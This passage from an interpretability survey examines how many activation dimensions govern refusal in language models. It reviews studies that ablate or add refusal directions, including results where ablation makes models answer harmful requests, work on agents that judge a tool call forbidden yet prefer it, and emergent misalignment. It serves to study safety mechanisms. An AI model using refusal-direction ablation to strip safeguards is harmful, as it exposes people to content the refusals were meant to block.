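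*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested the directions for its eleven categories in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an earlier Qwen 7B chat model. Adding any of them at sufficient strength generally made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and benign, and the trade-off between the two was nearly the same for every direction. The paper compares this to turning a single control knob.

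A single linear decision would produce this pattern. Suppose the model refuses when the score w·h exceeds a threshold, where h is the activation and w is a fixed vector. Adding αr to every activation raises every score by the same amount, α(w·r), so the requests keep their order. Every direction r that raises the score therefore gives the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals, and directions differ only in how far a given α moves the model along that trade-off.

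However, the experiment left little room for the directions to differ. Its 200 test prompts comprised 100 harmful requests, half of which the model had refused, and 100 benign requests split the same way, so the refusal rate started at 50% for both types. At the strengths used in the main results, nearly all the rates rose to close to 100%. In Gemma, for example, the eleven directions produced refusal rates of 92 to 100% on harmful requests and 93 to 100% on benign ones. Any vector that makes a model refuse almost everything will fall in that range. The results at weaker strengths are more informative. The directions for incomplete, ambiguous and unsupported requests, and for requests that treat the model as human, took effect a little more gradually at those strengths but followed the same general trade-off.

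Ablation separated the directions much more clearly. The table shows the percentage of previously refused harmful prompts, pooled over the categories, that the model no longer refused after researchers ablated one direction.

| Direction ablated | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective of the eleven | 0.9 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Most effective of the eleven | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
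| Direction from a mixture of all categories | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The mixed direction is also a single direction, but it was more effective than any of the others in every model. This suggests that the categories share a component that each category's own direction captures poorly. Sampling error may contribute, because each of the eleven category directions came from only 32 prompts of each type.

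It is less clear how well the main safety direction works, because the paper's findings are hard to reconcile. The paper reports that ablating this direction sharply reduced refusals on safety-related prompts and left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the four non-safety categories. In the pooled results, however, the same direction changed only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma.

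The eleven directions could differ and still share a common part. Their pairwise cosines are typically 0.4 to 0.6. If every pair had a cosine of 0.5, each direction could be the sum of one common direction and an unrelated remainder, with a cosine of √0.5, or 0.71, to the common direction. An uncentred SVD of the eleven unit-length vectors would then give one component with 55% of the total squared length and ten with 4.5% each. The effective rank at 95% would be 10, even if the common direction alone determined whether the model refused.

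### Whether a model refuses and how it words the refusal

If the part these directions share controls whether the model refuses, the parts that differ may control something else. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that the wording of replies depended on which direction the researchers added. Adding the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced replies about not being human, while adding safety directions produced replies about harm or illegality.

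Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured this change of wording in Gemma 2 9B. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model, such as requests to reveal its system prompt. The model refuses or deflects both, but when it responds to questions about itself, it usually mentions that it is a language model. The two directions that separate each kind of prompt from neutral questions were about 75° apart.

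They then added the direction for harmful content to the activations for questions about the model. At the highest strength, the average number of safety-related expressions, such as "harmful" or "illegal", rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random vectors of the same size gave averages of 1.13 to 2.16. The refusal rate stayed above 80%, so adding the direction changed the wording much more than it changed whether the model refused.

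With only ten test prompts, a few unusual replies could distort the average, but the median rose even more clearly, from 1.02 to 11.32. A more serious concern is that the list of safety expressions includes "I cannot provide", so some of the increase may come from the model switching to a stock refusal phrase without emphasizing harm any more than before.

The reverse experiment had a weaker effect. Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests raised the rate of expressions such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the harmful-content direction encodes both the category of the request and the vocabulary of refusal, while the other direction encodes mainly the category.

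Their ablations show how easily a change in wording can be mistaken for a change in the decision to refuse. Removing 250 learned features associated with questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions from 100% to 35%, according to a classifier based on short phrases. A language-model judge that separated formal refusals from softer deflections found that formal refusals fell from 65% to 40% and deflections rose from 35% to 50%. Only 10% of the replies were neither, so most of the apparent loss of refusal was a change in phrasing.

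A model might therefore need one dimension to determine whether it refuses and several more to determine how it refuses. The number of additional dimensions may depend partly on how varied the refusals in its training data were.

### Singular-value order and causal order

The template-matched matrix contains the differences between a safety-trained model and its base model. Nakamura ablated the matrix's leading components in a band of middle layers and tested the effect on 100 new harmful prompts. The table shows the proportion of prompts that each model refused.

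| Model | No ablation | First three components | Random three-dimensional subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The same number of components stopped refusal in one model, halved it in another and reduced it modestly in the third. In Gemma, the first component was enough by itself, but the other two models needed many more.

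| Components ablated | Qwen | Llama | Llama, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

In Llama, the leading component accounts for most of the matrix's squared size, but ablating it lowered refusal by only 12 percentage points. Ablating 20 components instead of 10, which adds a small share of the squared size, lowered refusal by 56 points. Refusal rose when the number of ablated components increased from three to five. When Nakamura ablated components one at a time, the refusal rate was 0.84 for the first, 0.99 for the second, and 0.94 for each of the third, fourth and fifth. The second-largest component had almost no effect, so ranking components by singular value does not rank them by their effect on refusal.

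A component may contribute to refusal even if ablating it alone changes nothing. If either of two components is enough to trigger refusal, the model will keep refusing until both are ablated. Ablating the second component together with each of the others would show whether it has a backup.

The smaller changes in the Llama results are also uncertain. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is 0.71 to 0.87 for three components and 0.85 to 0.96 for five, so part of the rise may be chance. Nakamura identified refusals by keywords and reports that a language-model judge agreed on all 150 Llama replies in an audit. But the audit also describes seven replies that contained a refusal keyword and still supplied harmful content. If the judge classed those seven as compliant, it agreed on about 95% of the replies, and the true refusal rates are slightly lower than reported.

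Gemma's result may be less specific to refusal than it looks. The leading component is effectively the average change from all of Gemma's chat training. Its average cosine with the refusal direction is 0.39, so ablating it would leave 1 − 0.39², or 85%, of the difference between harmful and harmless requests along that direction. Refusals may have disappeared because the ablation disrupted what the model had learned about responding to chat messages in general. The random subspaces do not rule this out, because they overlap little with that learned change. It would help to check whether Gemma still answered harmless questions normally after the ablation.

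Nakamura could also have ablated the leading component of the difference-in-differences matrix, which lies much closer to the refusal direction. If ablating that component alone stopped most refusals, the long curve in the table would mainly reflect the choice of matrix.

### Larger reasoning models

The single-direction account fits recent reasoning models less well. Winninger studied four Qwen 3 models of different sizes and one older model that does not reason before answering. He used a language model to judge how often each model answered harmful requests with harmful information. The ranges below cover several ways of estimating the directions.

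| Model | Unmodified | One direction removed | Five directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (non-reasoning) | 1% | 62–77% | 72–96% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 73–80% | 79–94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 45–52% | 56–92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 2–23% | 34–73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 0–6% | 12–19% |

No single direction had much effect on the two largest models. Even with five directions, the 14B model gave harmful information in fewer than a fifth of cases, so the experiment doesn't establish its causal rank. The 4B model responded harmfully only about half the time, which makes the evidence less clear-cut than Winninger's conclusion that one direction is enough in the smaller models.

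Model size can't be the whole explanation, since one direction had a large effect on the 7B non-reasoning model but a small effect on the 8B reasoning model. Winninger estimated the directions from the last token of the prompt, but reasoning models may reconsider a request many times before they answer, and different directions could matter later in the reasoning. The two models were also trained differently, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

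The direction counts are also approximate. Winninger's preferred method removes the first direction completely and the others only partly, so using five directions is not equivalent to fully ablating five dimensions. In the smallest model, removing random directions raised harmful responses from 22% to 45%, which suggests that some of the effect comes from general disruption to the model.

Inducing refusal gave a different count of dimensions from suppressing it. When Winninger added each of the first five directions separately to harmless requests in Qwen 3 8B, the first reliably produced refusals. The second produced some before the output became incoherent, the third and fourth had very little effect, and the fifth had none. Studying only one kind of intervention would therefore give an incomplete account of the refusal subspace.

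### Changing the language

A direction that suppresses refusal in English may not work in other languages. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) compared 385 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in 18 languages, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. They fitted a five-dimensional cone to each model's activations and measured the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along each direction, which they call the margin.

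| Model | First direction, English | First direction, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Aya | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama | 2.8 | 0.75 |

On average, the other four directions had margins near or below zero in the other languages. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that refusal across languages is effectively one-dimensional.

These cones were fitted to stored activations, without running the model with any direction changed, so they are not comparable with those of Wollschläger and colleagues. The results describe how well the directions separate prompts, which is closer to predictive rank than to causal rank. The method may also favour a single direction. The search began from the English refusal direction, and any direction at right angles to the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts has an average margin of zero, regardless of its effect on the model's behaviour.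 If the refusal direction is close to that average difference, the later directions start with almost no margin.

Interventions provide separate evidence that at least one refusal direction carries over across languages. According to Ifebi and colleagues, *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested English-derived refusal directions in other languages and found that they remained almost fully effective.

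Even the first direction had a margin near zero for the languages with the least training data, such as Yoruba and Zulu. The models often answered harmful requests in these languages. Ifebi and colleagues attribute this to the models failing to represent the requests as harmful, which would leave the refusal direction inactive. There would then be little refusal for ablation to remove, and the low refusal rate would not imply that refusal in those languages uses a different subspace.

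### Text and images

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, compared refusals triggered by text with refusals triggered by images. For image-triggered refusals, they paired each image with the same neutral instruction, so only the image differed. They found the directions that best separated harmful from safe inputs, ablated an increasing number of them, and compared the results with ablating random directions.

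The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, in percentage points.

| Directions ablated | Text | Text, random | Image | Image, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The text effect levels off at about 5 directions, while the image effect keeps growing up to 50 directions, so Li and colleagues conclude that text safety occupies about 5 dimensions and visual safety at least 50. In the four models where they could measure this contrast, they report that going from 5 to 50 directions increased the image effect by 9 to 35 points but changed the text effect by only 1 to 5.

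Subtracting the effect of random directions makes both numbers much less certain. With up to 100 directions, the text effect is never more than 5 points larger than the random effect. Five directions may be where the measurable effect stops growing, even though most text-triggered refusals remain. For images, the net effect is 25 points with one direction, 22 with five and 28 with 50, so one direction accounts for most of it. Before subtraction, the image effect grows from 33 points with five directions to 53 with 50, mainly because of disruption that random directions also cause.

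The team's experiments on single neurons provide better evidence of a difference between text and images. In each of ten models, the team found between 48 and 130 neurons that contributed to refusal triggered by text, and at most nine that contributed to refusal triggered by images. Replacing the text neurons' activations with their averages on safe requests lowered refusal of directly harmful requests by about 43 points on average. Doing the same with the image neurons changed it by about 1 point.

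When a harmful image came with a neutral instruction, replacing the text neurons' activations also lowered refusal by about 20 points on average, so text and image refusal share part of their mechanism. The average of 88 neurons for text does not imply 88 dimensions, because many neurons can write along the same direction.

The neuron search also supports the earlier caution about components that seem inert. Li and colleagues identified a set of neurons, silenced them, and searched again. The first search had found only 38 to 78% of the final text neurons, because the others took over the first set's function only after it was silenced.

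### Where "one" and "several" conflict

Studies that report one dimension contradict studies that report several only if they examine the same model and the same behaviour, and count dimensions the same way. Two models appear in enough of these studies to check for a contradiction.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, Winninger found that removing one difference-in-means direction led to harmful responses 65% of the time. Nakamura had to ablate ten SVD components in the same model to reduce refusal to 6%, and the first component alone had little effect. The two studies used different prompts, layers and measures, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The results are still compatible, because one well-chosen direction can have a large effect that is spread over many components of a matrix built for another purpose.

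In Gemma 2 9B, one mixed direction stopped 81% of refusals, while Khindkar and Povarova's results suggest that more than one direction affects the wording of refusals. These findings are compatible because a single direction can largely control whether Gemma refuses without controlling everything about how it refuses.

The cones are also compatible with the single-direction result, since each direction in a cone is meant to be sufficient by itself. They do contradict the stronger claim that the difference-in-means direction is the only direction that controls refusal. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found suggest that other directions control it too.

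No single direction that Winninger tried came close to stopping refusal in the larger Qwen 3 models, which conflicts with the evidence for a single refusal direction. One method searched for a direction by directly optimising the model's behaviour, and its best result with one direction in the 8B model was 23%. This is stronger evidence against a single direction than the failure of a simple average, although a search that included activations from the model's reasoning might still find one that works.

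## What controls does an intervention test of rank need?

A model represents far more features than its activations have dimensions, so features share directions, and removing any k dimensions destroys some information. An ablation can therefore change behaviour even if the removed directions have no special role. Its effect should be compared with the effect of removing other k-dimensional subspaces, not with zero.

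Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, divides the effect of ablating a random subspace by the effect of ablating the chosen one. The expected ratio is 1 if the chosen subspace matters no more than a random one, and it approaches 0 if ablating the chosen subspace has a much larger effect. The ratio depends heavily on how the researcher draws the random subspaces.

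### Random subspaces of equal rank

The simplest matched-rank control uses a subspace with a completely random orientation. If the columns of Q are k perpendicular vectors of length one that span it, then for any activation h with d coordinates,

average of |Qᵀh|² = (k/d)|h|²

This holds because the squared coordinates of h along any d perpendicular axes add up to |h|², and each axis has the same average share when the orientation is random. Removing 4 random dimensions out of 5,120 reduces an activation's squared length by only 0.08% on average, and removing 20 out of 4,096 reduces it by 0.5%. Removing such a small random subspace will rarely have much effect, so it is an easy control to beat.

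Nadaf's experiment studied misalignment, not refusal. Fine-tuning a chat model on risky financial advice can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same replies under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. SVD of the differences in activations gave a four-dimensional "persona" subspace at each of three layers. Nadaf fine-tuned the model while removing these subspaces from its activations, then tested it with nothing removed.

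The persona intervention reduced the misaligned share of answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. With random four-dimensional subspaces at the same layers, the share fell only to 27.5%, a drop 0.7% as large.

One weakness Nadaf points out in this control is that it used a single random draw, so its confidence interval reflects variation between prompts and training runs but not between random subspaces. As in parallel analysis, 19 draws would be enough for a test at the 5% level.

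The other weakness is probably more serious. The model's activations extended much further along the persona subspace than along a random one, so the ablations removed very different amounts. The experiment therefore can't show whether the effect came from removing this particular subspace or would come from removing any subspace the model uses heavily.

Random subspaces can also have a measurable effect. In another experiment, Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from writing into an eight-dimensional subspace of the weights. This lowered the model's preference for misaligned replies by 0.541 on a log-probability scale. The same constraint on a random subspace lowered it by 0.149, so over a quarter of the effect came from constraining the weights, regardless of which subspace was chosen.

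The effect of ablating a random subspace can grow quickly with its dimension, k. Jiang (2026) found this in *Refit the Probe*, using small models with 128-dimensional activations. Tasks included tracking how deeply brackets were nested and tracking whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even (parity). Jiang ablated directions that probes had used to read the answer and, for comparison, random subspaces of the same size. The table shows the percentage of above-chance accuracy that each model lost.

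| Task and model | 32 probe directions | 32 random | About 100 probe directions | About 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, Transformer | 83 | 4 | 93 | 59 |
| Brackets, LSTM (a recurrent network) | 57 | 28 | 86 | 63 |
| Parity, Transformer | 52 | 0 | 95 | 0 |

Removing 100 of 128 random dimensions takes away 78% of an activation's squared length on average. When this was done to the Transformer, it lost most of its accuracy on brackets but almost none on parity. The fraction of dimensions removed, k/d, therefore predicts how much of the activation an ablation removes, but not how much behaviour will change. Researchers need to run the control at every k on their curve, because a comparison that is fair at 32 dimensions may be uninformative at 100.

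### Shuffled bases

A random direction spreads its weight fairly evenly over all coordinates, whereas a direction computed from data may put most of its weight on a few. Shuffling controls for this difference by applying the same random permutation to the coordinates of every basis vector, so that (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) might become (0, 0.8, 0, 0.6). The vectors keep their lengths, their angles to one another and their mix of large and small entries, but the entries no longer correspond to the model coordinates they were computed for.

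Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Says Block, Still Acts*, a study of agents that judge a tool call to be forbidden but still prefer to make it. They used the SVD of gradients to compute one subspace that controls the judgment and another that controls the choice of action. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation would alter the output most.

To test whether judgment and action share directions, the team projected the average action direction onto the judgment subspace, added the result to the model's activations, and measured how far the model moved away from the forbidden action. They repeated the test with shuffled judgment bases, four random subspaces and the leading principal components of ordinary activations, at ranks from 1 to 16. In Gemma 3 27B, the judgment subspace stood out from these controls only at some middle layers, and its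 effect reversed at late layers.

For the main comparison at rank 16, the team rescaled each part to the same length before adding it. This prevents a part from looking weak just because it is short, but the expected effect of a random subspace is still above zero. A vector's projection onto a random 16-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional space has an average squared cosine of 16/5,120 with the original vector, or a cosine of about 0.056. If the effect is roughly proportional to that cosine, the rescaled random part should have about 5.6% of the full effect.

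The table compares the part of the action direction inside the judgment subspace with the part outside it. The outside part had nearly the full effect wherever the team reported both.

| Model and layer | Effect of part inside | Effect of part outside | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, layer 32 | 0.0110 | 0.1225 | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 32 | 0.0057 | 0.0403 | 14% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B, layer 24 | 0.0113 | 0.0240 | 47% |

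By this rough standard, the judgment subspace outperforms chance clearly in Mistral but only slightly in Qwen. All three results support the team's main conclusion that interventions outside the judgment subspace can still control action effectively.

Measuring the overlap between subspaces can't replace an intervention, as the same study shows. At layer 48 of Gemma, the two subspaces had an overlap (the average squared cosine of their principal angles) of 7.13%, compared with 0.30% for random subspaces, but even the full action direction had almost no effect at that layer.

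Overlap also needs an upper reference point. When Chen and colleagues estimated the same subspace from two halves of the data, the two estimates overlapped by only about 42 to 55%. An overlap of 2.5% between judgment and action is therefore low even allowing for estimation error.

### Matching how much of the activation a subspace contains

Random and shuffled subspaces capture less of the activations' variance than a subspace estimated from those activations. A usage-matched control corrects for this by using subspaces that capture a similar amount. Jiang did this for single directions, choosing random ones whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Ablating them removed at most 0.4% of above-chance accuracy in all 32 comparisons, so the variance removed does not by itself explain the damage from ablating probe directions. For larger subspaces, Jiang used random controls that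 were not matched for variance.

A covariance-matched control draws random directions with the same covariance as the activations, so they point mostly where the activations vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix, the variance along such a direction is roughly tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. As a share of the total variance, this is

tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ)² = 1/(participation ratio)

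If d is 4,096 and the participation ratio is 15, this is about 270 times the share of an ordinary random direction.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows what can go wrong without this control. To test whether refusal uses a model's representation of morality, the study measured the fraction of the refusal direction's length that lies in a three-dimensional moral subspace. This is a test of geometry rather than an ablation. A low fraction would suggest that refusal and the moral representation are separate.

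The study also included a positive control, a case that should pass the test. Reblitz-Richardson left out one moral direction at a time and projected it onto the others. At the last template token before OLMo-3 begins its reply, these directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for covariance-matched random directions. Because the test couldn't distinguish moral directions from random ones at that token, its result there was invalid and couldn't show that refusal is unrelated to morality.

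This happens because activations at that token have a participation ratio of 14.7, so a random direction behaves as if it had about 15 dimensions to point in. Three of those dimensions would contain √(3/14.7), or 45%, of its length by chance. The three other models in the study had ratios of 8.6 to 12.8 at the equivalent token. Ratios measured at ordinary content tokens exceeded 33.

Reblitz-Richardson therefore rejects this test wherever the participation ratio is below 30. At a ratio of 30, the chance level is √(3/30), or 0.32, for a three-dimensional subspace and 0.58 for a ten-dimensional one, so the minimum ratio should rise with the rank being tested.

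This matters for refusal because many studies measure it at the same kind of token, and it affects how to interpret small cosines there. OLMo-3's refusal and moral-judgment directions had a cosine of 0.10, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as a sign that the model actively separates them. But with 15 effective dimensions, random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.26, and roughly a third of random pairs would be at least as close to perpendicular. The result therefore doesn't show that the model keeps the two directions apart, though it also gives no evidence that they are related.

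For ablations, the strictest control for the amount of variance removed is to ablate the first k principal components, which contain more variance than any other k-dimensional subspace. If the model still refuses, the amount of variance removed can't explain why ablating a smaller refusal subspace stops refusal. But if ablating the components also stops refusal, the cause could be general damage or a refusal direction among them.

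### Damage to other behaviour

Even a well-matched random control does not show what else the chosen subspace does. Nadaf's persona ablation also removed the narrow behaviour, reducing the rate of reckless financial advice from 90% to zero. The subspace may represent misalignment or the ability to play a bad character, and Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish the two.

Nadaf ruled out one rival explanation, that the ablation worked by disrupting the model's usual assistant character. This was plausible because the persona direction had an average cosine of 0.565 with the direction for that character. After Nadaf made the persona subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction, ablating the subspace still reduced misalignment to zero. The same method could test whether a refusal subspace works through some other known direction, such as one for harmfulness.

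Reblitz-Richardson measured accuracy on moral judgment after ablating the refusal direction. In OLMo-3, accuracy barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.73. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.75 to 0.604, while random ablations left it at 0.747. Ablating the Llama direction therefore has a larger effect than ablating random subspaces, but the effect is not specific to refusal.

### Necessity and sufficiency

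A subspace is necessary for refusal if the model can't refuse without it, and sufficient if the model can still refuse when the rest of the activation is unavailable. Two redundant refusal signals may each be sufficient without being necessary. If refusal instead requires two signals together, each is necessary but not sufficient.

Whether a subspace is necessary can also depend on when it is removed. Removing Nadaf's persona subspace throughout fine-tuning prevented misalignment completely. Removing it from a model that was already misaligned only lowered the misalignment rate from 27.9% to 17.7%, so most of the behaviour remained without it. Removing a random subspace gave a rate of 28.2%.

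Adding a direction tests a weaker kind of sufficiency, because the rest of the activation stays in place. Nadaf added the leading persona direction to the original model at several strengths. When the added vector was 30% as long as a typical activation, 45.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with none for a random vector of the same length.

However, vectors of the same length did not disrupt the model equally. At 50% strength, the persona direction left only 4.7% of answers coherent, while the random vector left 86.9% coherent. Researchers should compare coherence as well as behaviour at each strength.

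### Refitting the probe

Ablating the direction a probe uses may not remove the information it reads. In Jiang's example, a model writes a binary value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Ablation leaves (0, y). The original probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. Whether the model's behaviour changes depends on which coordinate its later layers use.

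In Jiang's models, the information was still readable after the probe's direction was ablated. A newly fitted probe read bracket depth with 100% accuracy in one model, the same as before ablation, and parity with 98.8% accuracy in another, compared with 98.7% before. The presence or absence of a large drop in behaviour after ablation therefore shows whether the model depends on that direction, but not whether it needs the information.

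Jiang used iterative nullspace projection to remove the information more thoroughly. This method fits a probe, removes its direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance or the number of directions reaches a limit. Ablating a single direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the models' accuracy on parity and a related ordering task. Ablating the full set of directions eliminated 78 to 98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, compared with at most 4% for random subspaces.

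The number of directions that must be removed measures how many redundant linear copies of the information exist, not the representation's descriptive, predictive or causal rank. Parity is a single yes-or-no value, so one direction is enough to read it, but Jiang had to remove between 66 and 100 directions on average, depending on the model. In several models, probes still beat chance after 100 were removed.

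The method also has two limits. In one training run, removing 23 directions made parity unreadable to a linear probe, yet the model solved the task as well as before, perhaps because it used a nonlinear form of the information. In larger pretrained models, only 4 of 16 cases reached chance within 256 directions.

In a refusal study, a researcher could fit a new classifier to the ablated activations and test it on held-out requests. The labels should be the model's decisions before ablation, because the ablated model may no longer refuse anything. If the classifier succeeds, the ablation has disabled a direction without erasing the distinction between requests the model originally refused and those it answered.

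### Keeping only k dimensions

A stricter test of sufficiency removes everything outside the subspace. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, call this the minimal viable subspace method. At one layer, they replace every token's activation h with

μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

where μ is the average activation on neutral text and the columns of U span the k retained dimensions. Variation inside the subspace survives, and everything else takes its average value. Using the average instead of zero keeps the activation closer to its normal range.

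They learn U by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the restricted and unmodified models. Repeating this at several layers and ranks k gives a curve of held-out performance against k. The task is to judge whether short logical arguments are valid, and the tests include new content, new sentence patterns and nonsense words.

Two dimensions were enough to preserve performance on the logic task at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one was enough at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. Ablating these subspaces reduced accuracy on the task to about chance but had little effect on factual questions, working memory and multiplication. The subspaces were therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for the logic task at those layers.

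The model answered "1" for valid and "2" for invalid, so a single dimension might just carry the choice between two labels. Retaining only the logic subspace severely impaired performance on several control tasks that used the same labels, which counts against this explanation. Kean and Boix-Adsera also asked the same factual questions with the labels A and B.

The subspace could still carry the model's verdict on whether an argument is valid, rather than the reasoning that led to it. In Qwen, probes could decode validity almost perfectly by layer 21, just before the layer where two dimensions were enough. A verdict with two possible values needs only one dimension, however many the earlier computation used. The required rank also fell with depth, as we would expect if the subspace carried the verdict.

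For refusal too, a researcher would therefore need the curve at earlier layers, before the activations determine whether the model refuses or answers. A random subspace is also a poor control, because keeping 2 random dimensions out of 4,096 preserves almost nothing. A better control would be a subspace of the same rank, optimised in the same way for another task.

Reblitz-Richardson used a related test on refusal itself. For 42 pairs of matched requests to OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson copied part of one request's activation into the other's and measured how much of the effect of copying the whole activation this reproduced.

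| Moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of effect on moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Share of effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A single direction for harm reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, while a set of 16 moral directions reproduced less. Using more directions therefore doesn't make up for choosing the wrong ones. The evidence that refusal uses less of the moral subspace than judgment does is weaker, because the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

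Random directions had almost no effect at any rank, which suggests that they were not matched to the activations' covariance. The activations have only about 15 effective dimensions at this token, so 16 covariance-matched random directions might reproduce much of either effect.

### Ordinary concepts are also low-rank

Comparing with other concepts tests whether low rank is distinctive. Nakamura measured the effective rank of contrasts unrelated to safety, such as English versus French and questions versus statements, in the same three models as the safety audit. These contrasts had an effective rank of roughly 30 to 40 components, or about 0.8 to 1.0% of the activation's dimensions, which was 1.9 to 2.7 times the rank of the safety-training differences.

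The safety matrices were more concentrated, but both ranks are very small compared with the thousands of available dimensions. A model will produce a low-rank matrix for any concept it encodes along a few linear directions, such as danger or French. Nakamura therefore concludes that low rank alone does not identify a safety representation, and relies on ablation to connect the components to refusal.

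An experiment on a small artificial network shows that versions with equal effective rank can also respond very differently to ablation. Nakamura trained a network with 128 hidden units to give a "safe" output of 0 for certain inputs, and used a penalty to spread the effect of this training over more dimensions. Two penalty strengths both gave an effective rank of about 51. With the 40 largest components ablated, one version gave the safe output every time and the other only 10% of the time.

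The first version may be less robust than it appears. It gave the safe output 86% of the time before the ablation and 100% afterwards, but a network that had lost most of its information and output 0 for every input would also score 100%. Testing the first version's accuracy on ordinary inputs after the ablation would show whether its safety behaviour survived or the network had stopped working.

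## Does safety training determine the rank?

The differences that Labunets measured for 60 harmful requests to OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct had a stable rank (total squared size divided by that of the largest component) of only about 1 to 3, even though harmful requests cover topics as varied as fraud and explosives. Labunets suggests this is because refusals in training data tend to begin with the same word, so training would push activations in similar directions whatever the topic.

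Refusals in training data are repetitive. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of the two-word sequences in a dataset's replies were distinct. The share was 4.8% for the safety dataset WildJailbreak, 10.3% for the safety part of Tülu 3 and 15.2% for WildGuardMix, compared with 20.5% for general instruction data. These figures cover whole replies, so they don't show how often the first word repeats.

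### How a repeated first word affects training

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to give a high probability to each token of an example reply. If the reply starts with token r, the loss on that token is −log p(r), where p(r) is the probability the model gives it. The gradient of this loss with respect to the last layer's activation is

g = Wp − wᵣ

Here wᵣ is the output vector for token r, which the model multiplies by the activation to score that token. Wp is the average of all the tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Moving against the gradient adds wᵣ to the activation and subtracts Wp. If every refusal starts with "I", every gradient includes the same wᵣ, so the gradients will be similar unless Wp varies a lot between prompts.

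Labunets uses a matrix E to measure how concentrated the first words of refusals are. E has one row per refusal and one column per vocabulary token. Each row has a 1 in the column for that refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else.

No row has a 1 in two columns, so different columns are at right angles. The squared length of column k is cₖ, the number of refusals that start with token k. EᵀE is therefore a diagonal matrix with the counts cₖ on its diagonal, and the nonzero singular values of E are the square roots of those counts. The squared singular values add up to N, the number of refusals, which gives the lemma:

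stable rank of E = N/(largest count) = 1/(share of the commonest first word)

The table applies it to 80 refusals.

| First words | Largest count | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| The same word every time | 80 | 1 |
| 16 words, 5 refusals each | 5 | 16 |
| 16 words, one of which starts 40 refusals | 40 | 2 |

The last row shows that adding rare openings has little effect if one word still dominates.

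The lemma describes the target words, and the gradients can have a much lower rank. Suppose the model is certain to begin with "I", but the training refusals begin with m other words, all equally common. Every gradient then has the same Wp, because the model makes the same prediction each time. Before multiplication by the output vectors, the matrix of predictions minus targets has a total squared size of 2N and a largest squared singular value of N(1 + 1/m). Its stable rank is

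2m/(m + 1)

With 16 openings this is 1.88, and it can never reach 2.

Labunets found a similar limit in the OLMo model. He took 80 harmful prompts that the model refused with a reply starting with "I" and paired them with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 openings. The stable rank of the last layer's gradients rose at first but soon levelled off. At layer 7 it was about 2.3 times as high, and it ranged from half to nearly twice the stable rank of E. The lemma therefore predicts that more varied openings raise the rank, but it doesn't predict the size of the increase.

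### Do training steps resemble the refusal differences?

To measure how training affects a model's activations, Labunets took one small training step on the first token of a reply, recorded how the prompt's activation changed, and restored the weights before the next prompt. The replies were refusals, answers the model gave after ablation, or random English words.

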